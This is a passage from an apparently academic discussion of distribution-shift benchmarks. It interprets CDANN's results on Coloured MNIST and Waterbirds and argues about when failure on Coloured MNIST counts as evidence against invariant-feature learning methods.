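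In the experiments of Medina and colleagues, CDANN, which uses adversarial training to match features given the label, had a worst-group accuracy of 21% on Coloured MNIST and 85% on Waterbirds. Its average accuracy on Coloured MNIST was 35% with a spread of 24 points, so some runs probably learned shape while others failed completely. This suggests that the low score reflects unstable training more than an inability to reject colour. Waterbirds also isn't a natural shift, since its designers chose the backgrounds.

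The defence therefore holds only for methods that are supposed to find invariant features by comparing environments. If such a method's full procedure can't do so when the only misleading feature is an obvious colour and the environment labels are exact, its designers have no good reason to expect it to work on hospital scans. For a method that relies on something else, such as pretrained features or varied training images, failure on Coloured MNIST is weak evidence, and a test on data with the expected kind of shift is much more informative.
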